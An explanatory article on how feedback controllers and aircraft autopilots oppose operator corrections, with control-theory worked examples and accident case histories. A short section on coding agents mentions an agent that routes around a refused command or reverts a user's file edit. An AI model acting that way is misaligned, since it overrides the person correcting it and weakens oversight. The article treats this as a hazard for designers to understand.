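# When closed-loop automation treats operator corrections as disturbances

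## How feedback control works and how an operator can correct it

A feedback controller is a device or program that holds a quantity at a target by measuring it and counteracting any deviation. An aircraft autopilot is one example. If a pilot pushes the control column forward to lower the nose while the autopilot is on, the autopilot can adjust the tail to raise the nose, which has caught pilots by surprise. The longer the pilot pushes, the further the autopilot can move the tail to oppose the pilot.

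*Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), warns that pressure on the pitch controls while the autopilot is holding altitude "will cause the autopilot to trim against you". It advises pilots to leave the autopilot alone or switch it off, and never to "help" it. Pilots who tried to help have lost control and crashed in "more than a few events". China Airlines 140, which crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, had its tail set fully nose-up while the pilots' controls were set for nose-down, according to the NTSB (1994), the US accident investigation board.

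The pilot's push is a correction, a person's deliberate attempt to change what an automatic system is doing or has done. A system can cancel a correction, ignore it or learn from it. The autopilot in the example cancels it because of how control loops work.

### The closed loop

A car's cruise control has all the parts of a feedback control system. *Feedback Systems*, a university textbook (Åström and Murray, 2008), describes how it works. A sensor measures the car's speed, and the controller compares that measurement with the setpoint, the target value, which here is the speed the driver chose. The difference is the error. The controller uses the error to calculate a signal for the actuator, the device that opens or closes the throttle. The engine then changes the car's speed, the sensor measures the new speed, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because each part acts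 on the next all the way round.

In the textbook's simulation, the car then comes to a hill with a 4-degree slope, and the controller opens the throttle from 17 percent to almost fully open. The speed falls by less than one meter per second, and the car is back at the chosen speed after about 20 seconds. It recovers completely because of integral action, the part of the controller's output that keeps growing for as long as an error remains.

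The controller manages this without any information about the hill. It has only the speed to go on. The physics of the car fits in one line:

m · dv/dt = F − D

Here m is the car's mass, v its speed, F the force from the engine and D the sum of the forces holding the car back. Åström and Murray include gravity on the slope, rolling friction and air drag in D. If somebody leans on the hood to slow the car down, that force also becomes part of D, and the throttle opens to counter it just as it would on a hill.

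A disturbance is any influence on the controlled quantity that the controller did not command and works to cancel. The definition depends on where the influence enters the loop, not on who caused it or why. In Åström and Murray's general diagram, three signals reach the loop from outside. The setpoint goes into the controller. A "load disturbance" is added to the controller's output on its way to the thing being controlled. Measurement noise is added to the sensor's reading, and it matters less here because people seldom correct a machine by altering its sensor readings. Designers can tune the response to the setpoint separately from the resistance to disturbances, so the same controller can follow a turn of the knob promptly and resist a shove firmly, even when the same person makes both inputs for the same purpose.

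*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) models a robot arm whose movement depends on the sum of the turning forces that the robot commands at its joints and those that a person's hand produces there. According to the paper, the usual controllers treat the person's share as a disturbance. The arm may give way while someone is holding it, but it returns to its original plan when they let go.

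### How an aircraft controls its pitch

Pitch is the nose-up or nose-down angle of an aircraft, and the pilot controls it with surfaces on the tail. The larger one is the horizontal stabilizer, and smaller ones called elevators are hinged to its rear edge. When the pilot pulls the control column back, the rear edge of the elevators goes up, the airflow pushes the tail down and the nose rises. Pushing it forward does the opposite.

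An aircraft balances hands-off only within a narrow range of speeds, attitudes and power settings. Outside that range, a pilot with only elevators would have to keep steady pressure on the column, which is tiring. Trim removes that pressure. On small aircraft it is usually a small tab on the elevator. According to the FAA's *Flight Controls*, a companion handbook chapter, most jet transports instead tilt the whole stabilizer, and larger aircraft do this with a long screw turned by a motor. This trimmable horizontal stabilizer (THS) sets the aircraft's long-term balance, and the elevators make quicker adjustments around it. If the THS is far from where it should be, the aircraft is out of trim and will pitch strongly unless something holds a large force against it.

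Pilots trim by feel. If they have to keep pulling back on the column, they add nose-up trim until the pull is no longer necessary. An autopilot moves the controls through motors called servos, and most autopilots also have an autotrim function that follows much the same rule. According to *Autopilot, Yaw Damper, and Automatic Trim Operation*, a manual from the cockpit electronics maker Garmin, autotrim serves to "relieve/offload any sustained effort". This is sensible when the effort comes from a shift in the aircraft's balance, for instance as it burns fuel. In outline, the answer to the opening puzzle is that a pilot who keeps pushing forward on the column also creates a sustained effort. The servo has to pull nose-up to hold the target against the push, and autotrim relieves the servo by moving the stabilizer nose-up.

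The autopilot's target depends on its mode. In altitude mode, the target is the air pressure at the height where the pilot engaged the mode. In heading mode, it is a compass direction, which the autopilot keeps holding whatever route the pilot has programmed into the navigation computer. In vertical speed mode, it is a rate of climb or descent. If the pilot sets a steeper climb than the engines can sustain, the aircraft will stall, losing lift because the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Go-around mode is for abandoning a landing and climbing away. A pilot who loses track of the mode no longer knows the target and cannot easily predict which actions the autopilot will oppose. For this reason, the FAA tells pilots to include the mode display in their regular instrument check.

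Two other systems work alongside the autopilot. The autothrottle, which regulators call autothrust, sets engine power. It also affects pitch, because engines mounted below the wings tend to push the nose up when power increases. The flight director calculates how to steer the aircraft and shows the result as bars on the attitude display. The pilot can follow the bars by hand or let the autopilot follow them. Pilots sometimes get confused about which is happening, and the FAA lists this as a common error.

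### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a cycle with tools. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to write more of it. A coding agent usually works in a folder of files. A user sets a task, such as fixing a fault in a program. On each pass, the model takes in the task and a record of what it has read and done so far, then writes the next action, such as opening a file, changing some lines or running the tests. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is finished, or a limit or a person stops it.

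The parts of a coding agent correspond loosely to those of a control loop. The task is the setpoint, reading files and running tests is the measurement, a failing test is an error, and the tools are the actuators. But the agent's cycle need not include a formula that subtracts a measurement from a target, and it may have nothing that corresponds to integral action. The model can also take in reasons, such as a comment explaining a changed line, while an altitude sensor delivers one number. However, if somebody changes a file after the agent has read it, the agent's copy is out of date until it reads the file again. Researchers therefore cannot tell from an agent's design how it will respond to a correction, and have to test it.

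### Four places where a correction can enter

A person who disagrees with what an automatic system is doing can step in at four places.

| Where the correction enters | Aircraft | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint or mode | The pilot dials in a new altitude or selects another mode | The user gives a new instruction |
| Actuator | The pilot pushes the column against the autopilot | The user blocks a command, or alters it before it runs |
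| Controlled state | The pilot adds power, and the aircraft starts to climb | The user edits a file in the workspace |
| Off switch | The pilot presses the disconnect button | The user stops the run |

An operator can change the controller's setpoint or mode, which designers provide for making corrections. The controller then measures its error from the new target, so all its effort goes toward the correction. This fails when the operator adjusts something the current mode does not use, such as the programmed route when an autopilot is in heading mode. A new altitude replaces the old one in an autopilot, but a new instruction to an AI agent is usually added to the record alongside the old one, and the model has to work out how the two fit together.

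**Actuator.** The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), which guides manufacturers on certifying autopilots, defines an override as a crew action intended to "prevent, oppose, or alter" something an automatic system is doing, without disengaging the system first. When the pilot and autopilot push the same controls in opposite directions, this is called a force fight.

Designers use force as a proxy for the pilot's intention, which an autopilot cannot measure. Many autopilots switch off when the pilot pushes the column hard enough. The FAA wants the threshold high enough that a pilot who bumps the column while climbing into the seat does not disengage the autopilot. If the pilot pushes steadily but below the threshold, the autopilot stays on and works against the pilot. Some aircraft instead have control wheel steering, which converts the column's position into commands for the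 autopilot's servos, so the same hand movement can enter the loop as a command rather than a disturbance.

Coding agents can also treat a user's correction as a disturbance, though in a milder way. Many coding tools ask the user for permission before they run a command. A refusal stops that command but leaves the task unchanged, so the agent may look for another way to get the same result.

A person can change the **controlled state** directly, leaving the target and the actuators alone. If the pilot adds power in altitude mode, the aircraft begins to rise, and the autopilot measures the rise and lowers the nose. In an aircraft, changing the state is slightly hard to distinguish from acting through an actuator, because a physical state changes only when a force acts on it. In a folder of files the distinction is quite clear, because a human edit (a change that a person makes directly to the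 files, records or settings an agent is working on) takes effect at once and involves none of the agent's tools.

If the agent rereads the file after a user edits it, it may restore the old text, or it may keep the new text and build on it. Otherwise, it may overwrite the edit from a stale copy. The user can't tell from a lost edit whether the agent had read it, but the remedy depends on the cause. Making the agent reread its files would help with a stale copy, but not with an agent that reads an edit and reverses it.

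**Off switch.** Disengaging a system means switching it off so that it stops issuing commands. For US airliners, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, requires a quick-disengage control for the autopilot on each pilot's control wheel. Each pilot must also get a visual and audible warning after the autopilot disengages. Åström and Murray note that a car's cruise control disconnects when the driver touches the brake. Otherwise, the braking force would be part of D, and the throttle would open to counteract it.

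Disengaging the autopilot ends its opposition to the pilot but does not undo the effects. The stabilizer stays where autotrim left it, so a pilot who disengages during a force fight may have to control an aircraft that is badly out of trim. The FAA lists disengagement in that condition among the failures for manufacturers to consider. A coding agent stopped halfway likewise leaves unfinished changes in the folder for somebody to sort out.

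## Why a controller cancels a steady push from its operator

A few lines of algebra show why a steady push against a feedback controller has no lasting effect. Engineers use the word plant for whatever the controller acts on, such as an aircraft, a car or a boiler. Let y be the quantity that the sensor measures, r the setpoint, u the controller's output and h the operator's push, which adds to u at the actuator. With P for the plant and C for the controller, the whole loop is:

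y = P · (u + h)

u = C · (r − y)

The plant responds to the sum of u and h, so it makes no difference to the plant which of the two came from a person. The controller responds only to the error, r − y. Putting the second equation into the first and collecting the terms in y gives:

y = PC/(1 + PC) · r + P/(1 + PC) · h

P and C are transfer functions, formulas that describe how a linear system turns an input signal into an output signal. Small values of their variable, s, correspond to slow changes. Setting s to zero gives the ratio of output to input once the system has settled, which is what matters for a steady push.

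Integral action adds a term k/s to C, where k is the integral gain. As s goes to zero, this term grows without limit. PC/(1 + PC) then goes to 1, so y ends up exactly at the setpoint. P/(1 + PC) goes to 0, so a constant push has no lasting effect on y. This holds as long as the loop is stable, meaning it settles instead of swinging more and more widely.

The same two equations also give the controller's own output:

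u = C/(1 + PC) · r − PC/(1 + PC) · h

*Controller Design*, a chapter from a textbook on industrial controllers, gives all of these relations. In a loop that works purely from the error, PC/(1 + PC) describes how closely y follows the setpoint and, with a minus sign, how fully the controller opposes a push. A designer who makes y follow the setpoint more closely therefore also makes the controller oppose a push more fully, unless a filter on the setpoint separates the two.

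### A worked example

Take a plant that drifts back to zero when nothing acts on it:

dy/dt = −y + u + h

Time is in seconds and the setpoint is 0. The operator wants y to be −10 and pushes steadily with h = −10. Without a controller, u is zero and y settles where −y − 10 = 0, which is at −10, as the operator wanted.

A proportional controller's output is a fixed multiple of the error. Adding one with a gain of 4 gives u = −4y, and y settles at −2 while the controller pushes back with +8. The controller needs an error to produce any output, so it cannot remove the error completely. A higher gain only makes the remaining error smaller. Getting y to within 0.1 of the setpoint would take a gain of 99.

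Many robots that work close to people behave roughly like this. Losey and colleagues describe the most common method, impedance control, as making the arm act like a spring and damper centered on its planned path. In the worked example, y returns from −2 to 0 without overshooting when the operator lets go, because a proportional controller doesn't accumulate past error.

The last step is to add integral action, also with a gain of 4:

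u = −4y − 4 ∫ y dt

The table shows what happens after the operator starts pushing.

| Seconds | y, no controller | y, proportional only | y, proportional and integral | Output u of the controller with integral action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.95 | −0.79 | −0.78 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | −2.21 | −1.43 | −1.37 | 6.3 |
| 0.46 | −3.69 | −1.80 | −1.57 | 8.4 |
| 1 | −6.32 | −1.99 | −1.17 | 9.8 |
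| 2 | −8.65 | −2.00 | −0.45 | 10.0 |
| 4 | −9.82 | −2.00 | −0.06 | 10.0 |

With integral action, y dips to about −1.57 just under half a second into the push and then returns to 0, although the operator is still pushing just as hard. The controller's output has grown to +10, which exactly cancels the push. Somebody watching only y would see a small wobble and then a system on target, with no sign that two forces of 10 are opposing each other.

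Åström and Murray give a short argument that the error must be zero if the loop settles. Once the loop has settled, u is constant. Any remaining error would keep the integral growing, and u with it, so there can be no error left. The argument doesn't require the plant to be linear.

Pushing for longer doesn't help the operator either. Åström and Murray also show that the error from a steady push, added up over time, equals the size of the push divided by the integral gain. Here that is 10/4, or 2.5. Nearly all of it accumulates within a few seconds, even if the operator keeps pushing for an hour.

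If the operator instead enters a setpoint of −10 and stops pushing, y goes to −10 and stays there. It is within 2 percent of that value after one second. The controller's output starts at −40 and settles at −10, the same amount the operator was supplying by hand.

Engineers call this common kind of controller PI, for proportional and integral, or PID when it also has a derivative term that responds to how fast the error is changing. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97 percent of the regulatory controllers used PID.

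### Letting go and switching off

The operator eventually has to stop pushing. Suppose y is back at 0 while the operator is still pushing with −10 and the controller is applying +10 to cancel it.

If the operator lets go while the controller is on, the controller's +10 is unopposed, so y rises to about +1.57, the mirror image of the original dip. It then returns to 0 as the controller's output falls. The operator briefly sees y move in the opposite direction from the one they wanted.

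Suppose instead that the operator switches the controller off while still pushing, and that the actuator stays frozen at +10. The two forces still balance, so y stays at 0. An operator who expected the controller's resistance to disappear may conclude that the switch didn't work, or that the controller wasn't the problem.

If the operator lets go, nothing reduces the +10. y passes +5 after 0.7 seconds and continues to +10, as far above the setpoint as the operator wanted it below. This is a small version of what happens when a pilot stops pushing in an aircraft that is out of trim. Releasing the push moves y by 10 with the controller off, compared with 1.57 when it was on. To keep y at 0, the operator has to keep pushing or find another way to bring the actuator back.

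How likely an actuator is to freeze depends on where the integration takes place. *Implementation*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes systems in which a motor does the integrating, outside the controller. The controller sets how far the motor moves each time, and the motor's position is the running total of those movements. Cutting the motor's power does not erase the total. On the Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya, the stabilizer acted as the integrator.

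### Integral windup

So far the actuator has been able to supply whatever the controller commanded, but real actuators have limits. A valve or throttle can't open any further once it is fully open. When an actuator reaches its limit, engineers say it saturates.

Suppose the actuator in the example can supply at most 8 in either direction. The operator's push of −10 now exceeds the actuator's output by 2, and y settles at −2. Because the error never goes away, the integral term keeps growing by 8 every second, which engineers call integral windup. After ten seconds of pushing, the controller commands about 85 while the actuator still supplies 8.

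When the operator lets go, the integral term takes another 2.4 seconds to run down far enough for the controller's command to fall below the actuator's limit of 8. During that time the actuator stays at its limit, and y climbs to about +7.1. Without the limit, y would have peaked at +1.57. The weaker actuator lets the operator move y a little while they are pushing, but it makes y swing much further after they stop.

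Åström and Murray show windup in a simulated car on cruise control that meets a 6-degree hill. The hill is so steep that the car slows down even with the throttle fully open. The car gets back to its chosen speed 20 seconds after reaching the hill, but by then the integral term is so large that the throttle stays fully open. The car goes well over the chosen speed and takes another 15 seconds to settle.

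Windup can also occur without saturation. Control Global's *The power of external-reset feedback* (2006) describes it as a problem of any open loop, where the controller keeps integrating the error even though no amount of control effort can bring it to zero. This can happen when an operator takes over a valve by hand and the controller keeps calculating in the background.

### Partial cures

Designers have several ways to stop windup. *PID Control*, from the same textbook as the two chapters above, describes a method called back-calculation. The controller feeds the difference between its calculated output and the actuator's actual output back to the integrator. This keeps the calculated output close to the actuator's limit. Another method, conditional integration, stops the integrator whenever the actuator is at its limit and further integration would push the calculated output further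 past it. In the example above, y rises to only about +0.4 after the operator lets go with conditional integration, compared with +7.1 without it.

Neither method does anything until the actuator reaches its limit. In the original example, the actuator could supply the full +10, so the controller cancelled the push without reaching that limit. The difference that back-calculation relies on was therefore zero throughout.

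**Tracking** handles operator takeovers. Most industrial controllers have a manual mode, in which the operator sets the actuator directly and the controller's output is not used. Without tracking, the integrator keeps running in this mode. Suppose the operator holds the actuator at −10, with y at −10 and the setpoint still at 0. The error is 10, so the integral term grows by 40 every second. If it starts from zero and the operator switches back to automatic after ten seconds, the actuator command immediately jumps from −10 to +440. Tracking prevents this by continually adjusting the integrator so that the controller's output follows the operator's setting.

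*Implementation* defines bumpless transfer as making the manual and automatic outputs coincide at the moment of switching, so that the actuator doesn't jump. But the setpoint is still 0, so once the controller takes over, it brings y smoothly back to 0 and removes what the operator did in manual mode. To make the change last, the operator also has to change the setpoint.

Bumpless transfer from automatic to manual can even hide the danger. To keep the handover smooth, the actuator stays where the controller left it. If the operator is pushing against the controller at that moment, the actuator stays at +10 and nothing seems to happen. If it instead returned to zero when the controller switched off, y would move to −10. The move might be uncomfortably abrupt, but it would take y where the operator was trying to send it.

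A tracking circuit can copy the signal from the manual control unit, but an operator who pushes directly on the machinery bypasses that unit and produces no signal to copy. An autopilot that disconnects under a hard push can stop opposing the operator before much opposing output has built up.

### The internal model principle

An integrator cancels a constant push exactly, while a proportional controller never quite does. This follows from a general rule called the internal model principle, the subject of Wonham and Francis's *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976). Francis and Wonham's *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975) proved a version of it for linear systems with several inputs and outputs. To stay stable and keep its outputs on target even when the plant differs slightly from the design, a controller needs feedback from the quantity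 it controls and a copy of the "dynamic structure" of the signals it has to follow or cancel.

For a constant push, the copy is an integrator. A constant signal obeys the rule dh/dt = 0, and so does the output of an integrator with no error coming in. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) puts an integrator in the controller because an integrator can generate any unknown constant disturbance. The controller doesn't need a measurement of the push's size, because feedback adjusts the integrator's output until it matches the push.

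This controller does not fully cancel a push that keeps changing. Suppose the operator in the example increases the push by 10 every second. The controller's output also keeps growing, but it stays slightly behind, and y settles at −2.5. The operator can hold y away from the setpoint only by continuing to increase the force, and the longer they do so, the larger the controller's output is when they let go. Rocking the control back and forth also moves y. A push that swings between −10 and +10 about once every three seconds moves it by 2 in each direction. Designers can cancel these pushes too, by adding a second integrator for the steadily growing push or an oscillator of the right frequency for the rocking.

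In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) names the integrator in a PID controller as a familiar instance of an internal model, but cautions that the principle represents only a primitive kind of intelligence and leaves learning and problem-solving open. In the example, the integrator ends up holding the value +10, which an engineer can read as an estimate of the push with the sign reversed.

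In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) define a model as a mapping from a complicated system to a simpler one that changes in step with it. The mapping belongs to the designer's description of the two systems, and the controller need not contain a separate part that represents the outside world. They prove that such a controller can also be interpreted as a reasoner that updates beliefs, though in a very weak sense, because the reasoner makes no real use of its observations. They add that the same system can have many such interpretations. We can therefore describe the integrator as believing that there is a push of −10, but the mathematics does not require that description.

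Baltieri and colleagues also question some of the principle's usual assumptions, including the assumption that the controller runs without any input once the system is on target. This fits the worked example, where the integrator holds its value when the error is zero, but not a controller that must keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin around the target.

### Conditions for the result

The algebra at the start of this section assumes that the loop is linear and stable, but feedback can make a stable system unstable. In an example from Åström and Murray, a plant with three lags in a row is stable under proportional control at low gains but becomes unstable at a gain of 8. In an unstable loop, the effects of a push or any other disturbance don't fade away.

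The actuator must also have enough authority to match the operator's push. Otherwise, the operator gets part of what they wanted, as in the windup example. According to *Controller Design*, actuator limits are especially serious when the plant is unstable by itself, because the system may reach a state from which the controller cannot recover it.

Under these conditions, the proof uses only the equations of the loop, which contain no term for a goal, belief or motive beyond the setpoint r, a number somebody chose. The controller in the example cancels the operator's push completely without any information that the operator exists. A machine undoing what a person has done to it is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the machine has a reason for resisting. The proof also does not imply that every system with a target will cancel a correction. A system can do so only if it measures the effect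 of the push and keeps adding to its response while an error remains.

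## Aircraft upsets and the changes made to autopilots

Before China Airlines 140 crashed at Nagoya in 1994, the first officer had accidentally put the Airbus A300 into go-around mode during the approach. The first officer then pushed the column forward to continue the landing, and the autopilot moved the stabilizer fully nose-up against the push. Other crews have lost or nearly lost control in different ways while an autopilot was on. Some autopilots compensated for a problem so well that the crew noticed it only when the autopilot reached its limits. Others disconnected abruptly while a pilot was pulling on the column, or so quietly that nobody noticed. No single change prevents all of these problems, because an autopilot that disconnects more easily is less likely to oppose the pilot's inputs but more likely to disconnect by accident.

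### Trim that opposes the pilot

An Airbus A310 of the German airline Interflug had a similar upset three years before Nagoya and survived it. On February 11, 1991, air traffic control told the crew to go around during their approach to Moscow. The autopilot began to climb in go-around mode. The captain thought the nose was too high and pushed the column forward. According to the NTSB, the crew apparently did not realize that they were resisting the autopilot, which was moving the stabilizer against their elevator commands.

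The aircraft pitched up severely three times and slowed almost to a stall at the top of each climb. During the first climb it passed 1,500 feet, the height above which a push on the column could disengage the autopilot, and the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft still pitched up twice more because the crew did not know the stabilizer's position.

Only the first pitch-up, therefore, began with the autopilot on. The later ones resemble the frozen actuator in the worked example, where the controller is off but its last output remains. An aircraft with its stabilizer set far nose-up balances only at a very low speed. Each time it dives and gains speed, the nose tends to come up again, until somebody changes the trim or the power. The Interflug crew eventually regained control and landed with no one hurt.

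The Interflug crew had selected go-around mode on purpose, whereas the first officer at Nagoya triggered it by accident. Besides knowing the mode, a pilot evidently had to know that pushing the column in this mode at low altitude would not switch the autopilot off.

In 1994 the NTSB was also trying to confirm a report of a similar event on an Eastern Airlines A300 approaching Atlanta in 1987. Boeing's MCAS, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, was different because it trimmed the aircraft in response to a faulty sensor reading rather than a pilot's push on the controls.

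### An autopilot that hides a growing imbalance

On February 19, 1985, China Airlines 006, a Boeing 747SP, was crossing the Pacific at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost thrust. The left engines were then producing more thrust than the right, which turned the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot did not control the rudder in cruise and kept the wings level with the roll controls alone.

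As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot needed more and more left roll to keep the wings level, until it could apply no more. The aircraft then began to roll right. By the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft had rolled more than 60 degrees and its nose had dropped. It fell about 31,500 feet in less than two and a half minutes before the captain recovered. The Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, gives peak loads of 4.8 and 5.1 times the force of gravity during the descent. The official probable cause, which the database reproduces, was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments. The captain's over-reliance on the autopilot was a contributing factor.

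In this case the autopilot was doing its job by cancelling a genuine disturbance, and nobody was trying to correct it. The autopilot was controlling bank and kept the wings level, so the crew could not see the imbalance there. The evidence was in the position of the control wheel, which kept turning further to the left. When the autopilot ran out of authority, the crew had to take over an aircraft that was already rolling.

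Current FAA guidance describes this hazard. An autopilot may hold a roll command for a long time because of ice on one wing, a fuel imbalance or uneven thrust, and the aircraft may then roll suddenly when the autopilot disengages. The guidance recommends that manufacturers consider what engineers call a "bark before bite" alert, which comes early enough for the crew to take control before the autopilot disengages.

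In 1992 the NTSB warned that Boeing 747 crews on long cruise flights might not notice a slow roll caused by a failed autopilot in time to prevent a loss of control. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), the rule that now governs override, mistakenly attributes one of the 1992 recommendations to the Nagoya accident, which happened two years later. Better fault detection would have helped those 747 crews but not the crew at Nagoya, where the flight control systems had not failed.

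### Overrides that end in a sudden disconnection

If an autopilot disconnects while a pilot is pulling against it, the full force of the pull can suddenly take effect. The NTSB (1999) described two upsets that happened this way on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner.

On July 13, 1996, American Airlines 107 was descending to 24,000 feet on autopilot. With about 1,000 feet to go, the captain became concerned that the aircraft might not level off and told the first officer to slow the descent. The first officer turned a thumbwheel that adjusts the autopilot's rate of descent, with little effect. The captain then pulled back on the control column and, while still pulling, disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft immediately pitched up, with a load of 2.3 times the force of gravity, and then oscillated. Four people were hurt, one seriously.

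The thumbwheel was a legitimate way to correct the autopilot, and the autopilot accepted the correction. But turning the wheel also interrupted the altitude capture mode, which was already leveling the aircraft off and could not resume until the wheel had been still for two seconds. The first officer turned it seven times, which kept preventing the level-off that the captain was worried about. The crew had no reason to expect this effect, and the NTSB found that the airline's operations and training staff did not know about the delay.

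The other upset happened on June 8, 1997, as Japan Airlines 706 descended toward Nagoya. As the NTSB understood it, the captain thought the aircraft was about to exceed its maximum speed and pulled back on the column with the autopilot on. The autopilot disconnected when the force reached about 50 pounds. The aircraft then pitched up and down several times, with loads between +2.78 and −0.5 G. A negative load moves anything loose in the cabin toward the ceiling. The upset injured 13 people, and a flight attendant died of the injuries in 1999.

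The MD-11 autopilot disconnected when a monitor detected too large a difference between the elevator's actual position and the position the autopilot had commanded. The trigger was this difference, not a measured 50-pound pull, and by then the pilot could be pulling very hard. The MD-11 also needs much lighter column forces in cruise than many pilots are used to, so a pull that barely moves the elevator against the autopilot can be far too strong once the autopilot disconnects.

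The pilots' union ALPA Japan disputes this account of flight 706. The official Japanese investigation concluded that the captain had pulled on the column to limit the speed, which disrupted the autopilot and caused the sharp nose-up movement. ALPA Japan's *The misconceptions of the accident investigation by Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission* (2014) quotes and rejects that conclusion. In ALPA Japan's *Japan Airlines 706 Accident Investigation Report*, produced with an association of the airline's captains, the captain denies applying any force against the autopilot. According to that report, a sensor on the control column recorded a nose-up force of about 10 pounds in the nine seconds before the upset, with a brief peak of 21.

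Prosecutors charged the captain with professional negligence causing death and injury. According to ALPA Japan's *日本航空 706 便（MD-11 型機）事故*, a Japanese-language account of the case, the Nagoya District Court acquitted the captain because the accident had not been foreseeable. The union had a clear interest in defending the captain, but its sensor figures are specific and do not fit easily with a pull of 50 pounds. The evidence from American 107 is simpler, since its captain was already pulling when the autopilot went off and the flight recorder shows the jolt immediately afterward.

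### A release that nobody notices

An autopilot function can also disengage when nobody intends it to. On December 29, 1972, Eastern Air Lines 401, a Lockheed L-1011, was flying on autopilot at 2,000 feet near Miami while the crew tried to find out why a landing-gear light had not come on. Someone probably leaned on a control column just hard enough to release the autopilot's altitude hold. The aircraft descended so gently that the crew did not notice until just before it hit the Everglades, killing about a hundred people.

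The autopilot responded to an accidental push as if it were a deliberate correction and stopped holding altitude, but the crew believed it was still doing so. A warning when the whole autopilot disconnects does not necessarily solve this problem, because an autopilot can stay on and change only its mode. In its guidance, the FAA notes that a change on the mode display may not be enough to catch a busy crew's attention. It tells manufacturers to consider what would happen if the crew missed the change, and to add an alert if necessary.

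### How autopilot designs differed in 1994

After the Nagoya crash, the NTSB compared the Airbus A300 and A310 with airliners from Boeing and Douglas. According to the A300's operating manual, a pilot could disengage the autopilot above 1,500 feet by pushing or pulling the control column with about 33 pounds of force. Below 1,500 feet in land or go-around mode, no amount of force on the column would disengage it.

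The manual trim switches on the control wheel didn't help either. Using them disengaged the autopilot in most modes, but in land and go-around modes the switches neither disengaged it nor moved the stabilizer.

The pilots also had few cues that the stabilizer was moving. When they trimmed by hand, they heard a distinctive sound that the NTSB called a "whooler". When the autopilot trimmed, the whooler did not sound, and the trim wheel in the cockpit turned almost silently. The A300 had no warning light for an out-of-trim condition. The NTSB thought the A300 and A310 were the only large airliners without a warning for stabilizer movement.

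Boeing and Douglas used several methods, though not every aircraft had all of them. Their autopilots could disconnect when:

- the pilot's and the autopilot's elevator commands differed;
- the pilot applied enough force in pitch or roll;
- the pilot operated the trim switches or trimmed the stabilizer manually.

Some aircraft also had cutout switches that stopped the electric trim when the pilot moved the column far enough in the opposite direction. This kept opposing trim from accumulating, roughly as conditional integration keeps the integral term from accumulating when a controller is at its limit, except that the pilot's opposition triggered the switch. Another protection blocked nose-up autopilot trim in go-around mode, which would have prevented the movement that put China Airlines 140 out of trim. Warnings included a horn for stabilizer motion and a trim wheel that pilots could see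 and hear turning. The NTSB emphasized that these systems worked at any altitude and in any mode.

It concluded that the Nagoya accident would probably not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected when the pilot pushed the control column, or if an alert had told the crew that the stabilizer was moving. The case for the alert seems strong, because the crew at Moscow still needed to know the stabilizer's position after the autopilot was off, and the disconnection did not show it.

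The MD-11 upsets later showed that disconnecting the autopilot is not always safe. The monitor on the MD-11, a Douglas design, worked much like the first item in the list above, by detecting a disagreement about the elevator. In 1999 the NTSB called the MD-11 design unacceptable. It said that a feature already on some other airliners, which disconnected the autopilot whenever pilots applied force to the controls, would have prevented both upsets.

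### The directives after Nagoya

Airbus had designed a partial fix before the accident. A service bulletin of June 24, 1993 offered new software for the A300-600's flight control computers. With this software, a force of about 33 pounds would disengage the autopilot in land and go-around modes if the aircraft was more than 400 feet above the ground. Airbus classed the bulletin as recommended rather than mandatory, and China Airlines had not yet installed it on the aircraft that crashed.

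Airbus excluded the last 400 feet because pilots should need only slight inputs there to refine the approach. It also argued that a pilot who fought the autopilot so late would not build up very high forces before landing. The NTSB thought the stabilizer would still have time to reach its limit. A rough calculation supports this. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet per minute, an airliner takes about 34 seconds to descend 400 feet. At Nagoya, the stabilizer moved from its normal position to fully nose-up in 18 seconds.

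Within a few months of the crash, regulators made the modification mandatory, but their deadlines differed widely. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the official Japanese report on Nagoya, lists their actions. On May 3, 1994, a week after the accident, Taiwan's authorities told China Airlines to modify its aircraft promptly, and the airline finished by September 7. The French directive took effect on August 27 and gave operators 24 months. The US directive took effect on November 2 and gave operators 60 days to modify the computers and 10 days to revise the flight manual. Airbus reclassified its bulletin as mandatory on December 13.

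The US directive required less than the NTSB had asked for. The NTSB wanted the autopilot to disconnect under a specified input at any altitude and in any mode, and it wanted an alert whenever the stabilizer moved. The directive required a revision to the manual and the existing Airbus modification, which still had the 400-foot limit.

Regulators and Airbus also seem to have disagreed about which aircraft had the problem. Airbus told the NTSB that older A300s did not need this modification because their performance and autopilot logic were significantly different. But on May 12, Japan's Civil Aviation Bureau told the airline Japan Air System to take precautions with its older A300s too. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission says those aircraft had the same automatic flight system characteristics as the A300-600.

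The Commission's recommendations of July 1996 went beyond the modification. It asked France to have Airbus review the disconnect and override functions so that crews could control the aircraft by applying force to the controls at any altitude or phase of flight. It also asked Airbus to consider functions that would stop a prolonged override from driving the stabilizer out of trim. Finally, it asked for warnings when the stabilizer was near an out-of-trim position or had been moving for too long, whether or not the autopilot was on. These warnings would also cover a crew in the position of Interflug's, with the autopilot off and the stabilizer still nose-up.

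The Commission also called for better training, but it did not think training could solve the problem. It argued that people think less flexibly under stress and have little practice with functions they rarely use. It therefore wanted designers to account for how pilots actually behave in an emergency.

### The current certification rule

Until 2006, US certification rules addressed conflicts between pilot and autopilot mainly by requiring that the pilot be able to disengage the autopilot quickly and positively. The official compliance guidance dated from 1968. Designers assumed that a dissatisfied pilot would always disengage the autopilot before touching the controls, according to the FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), which proposed the new rule.

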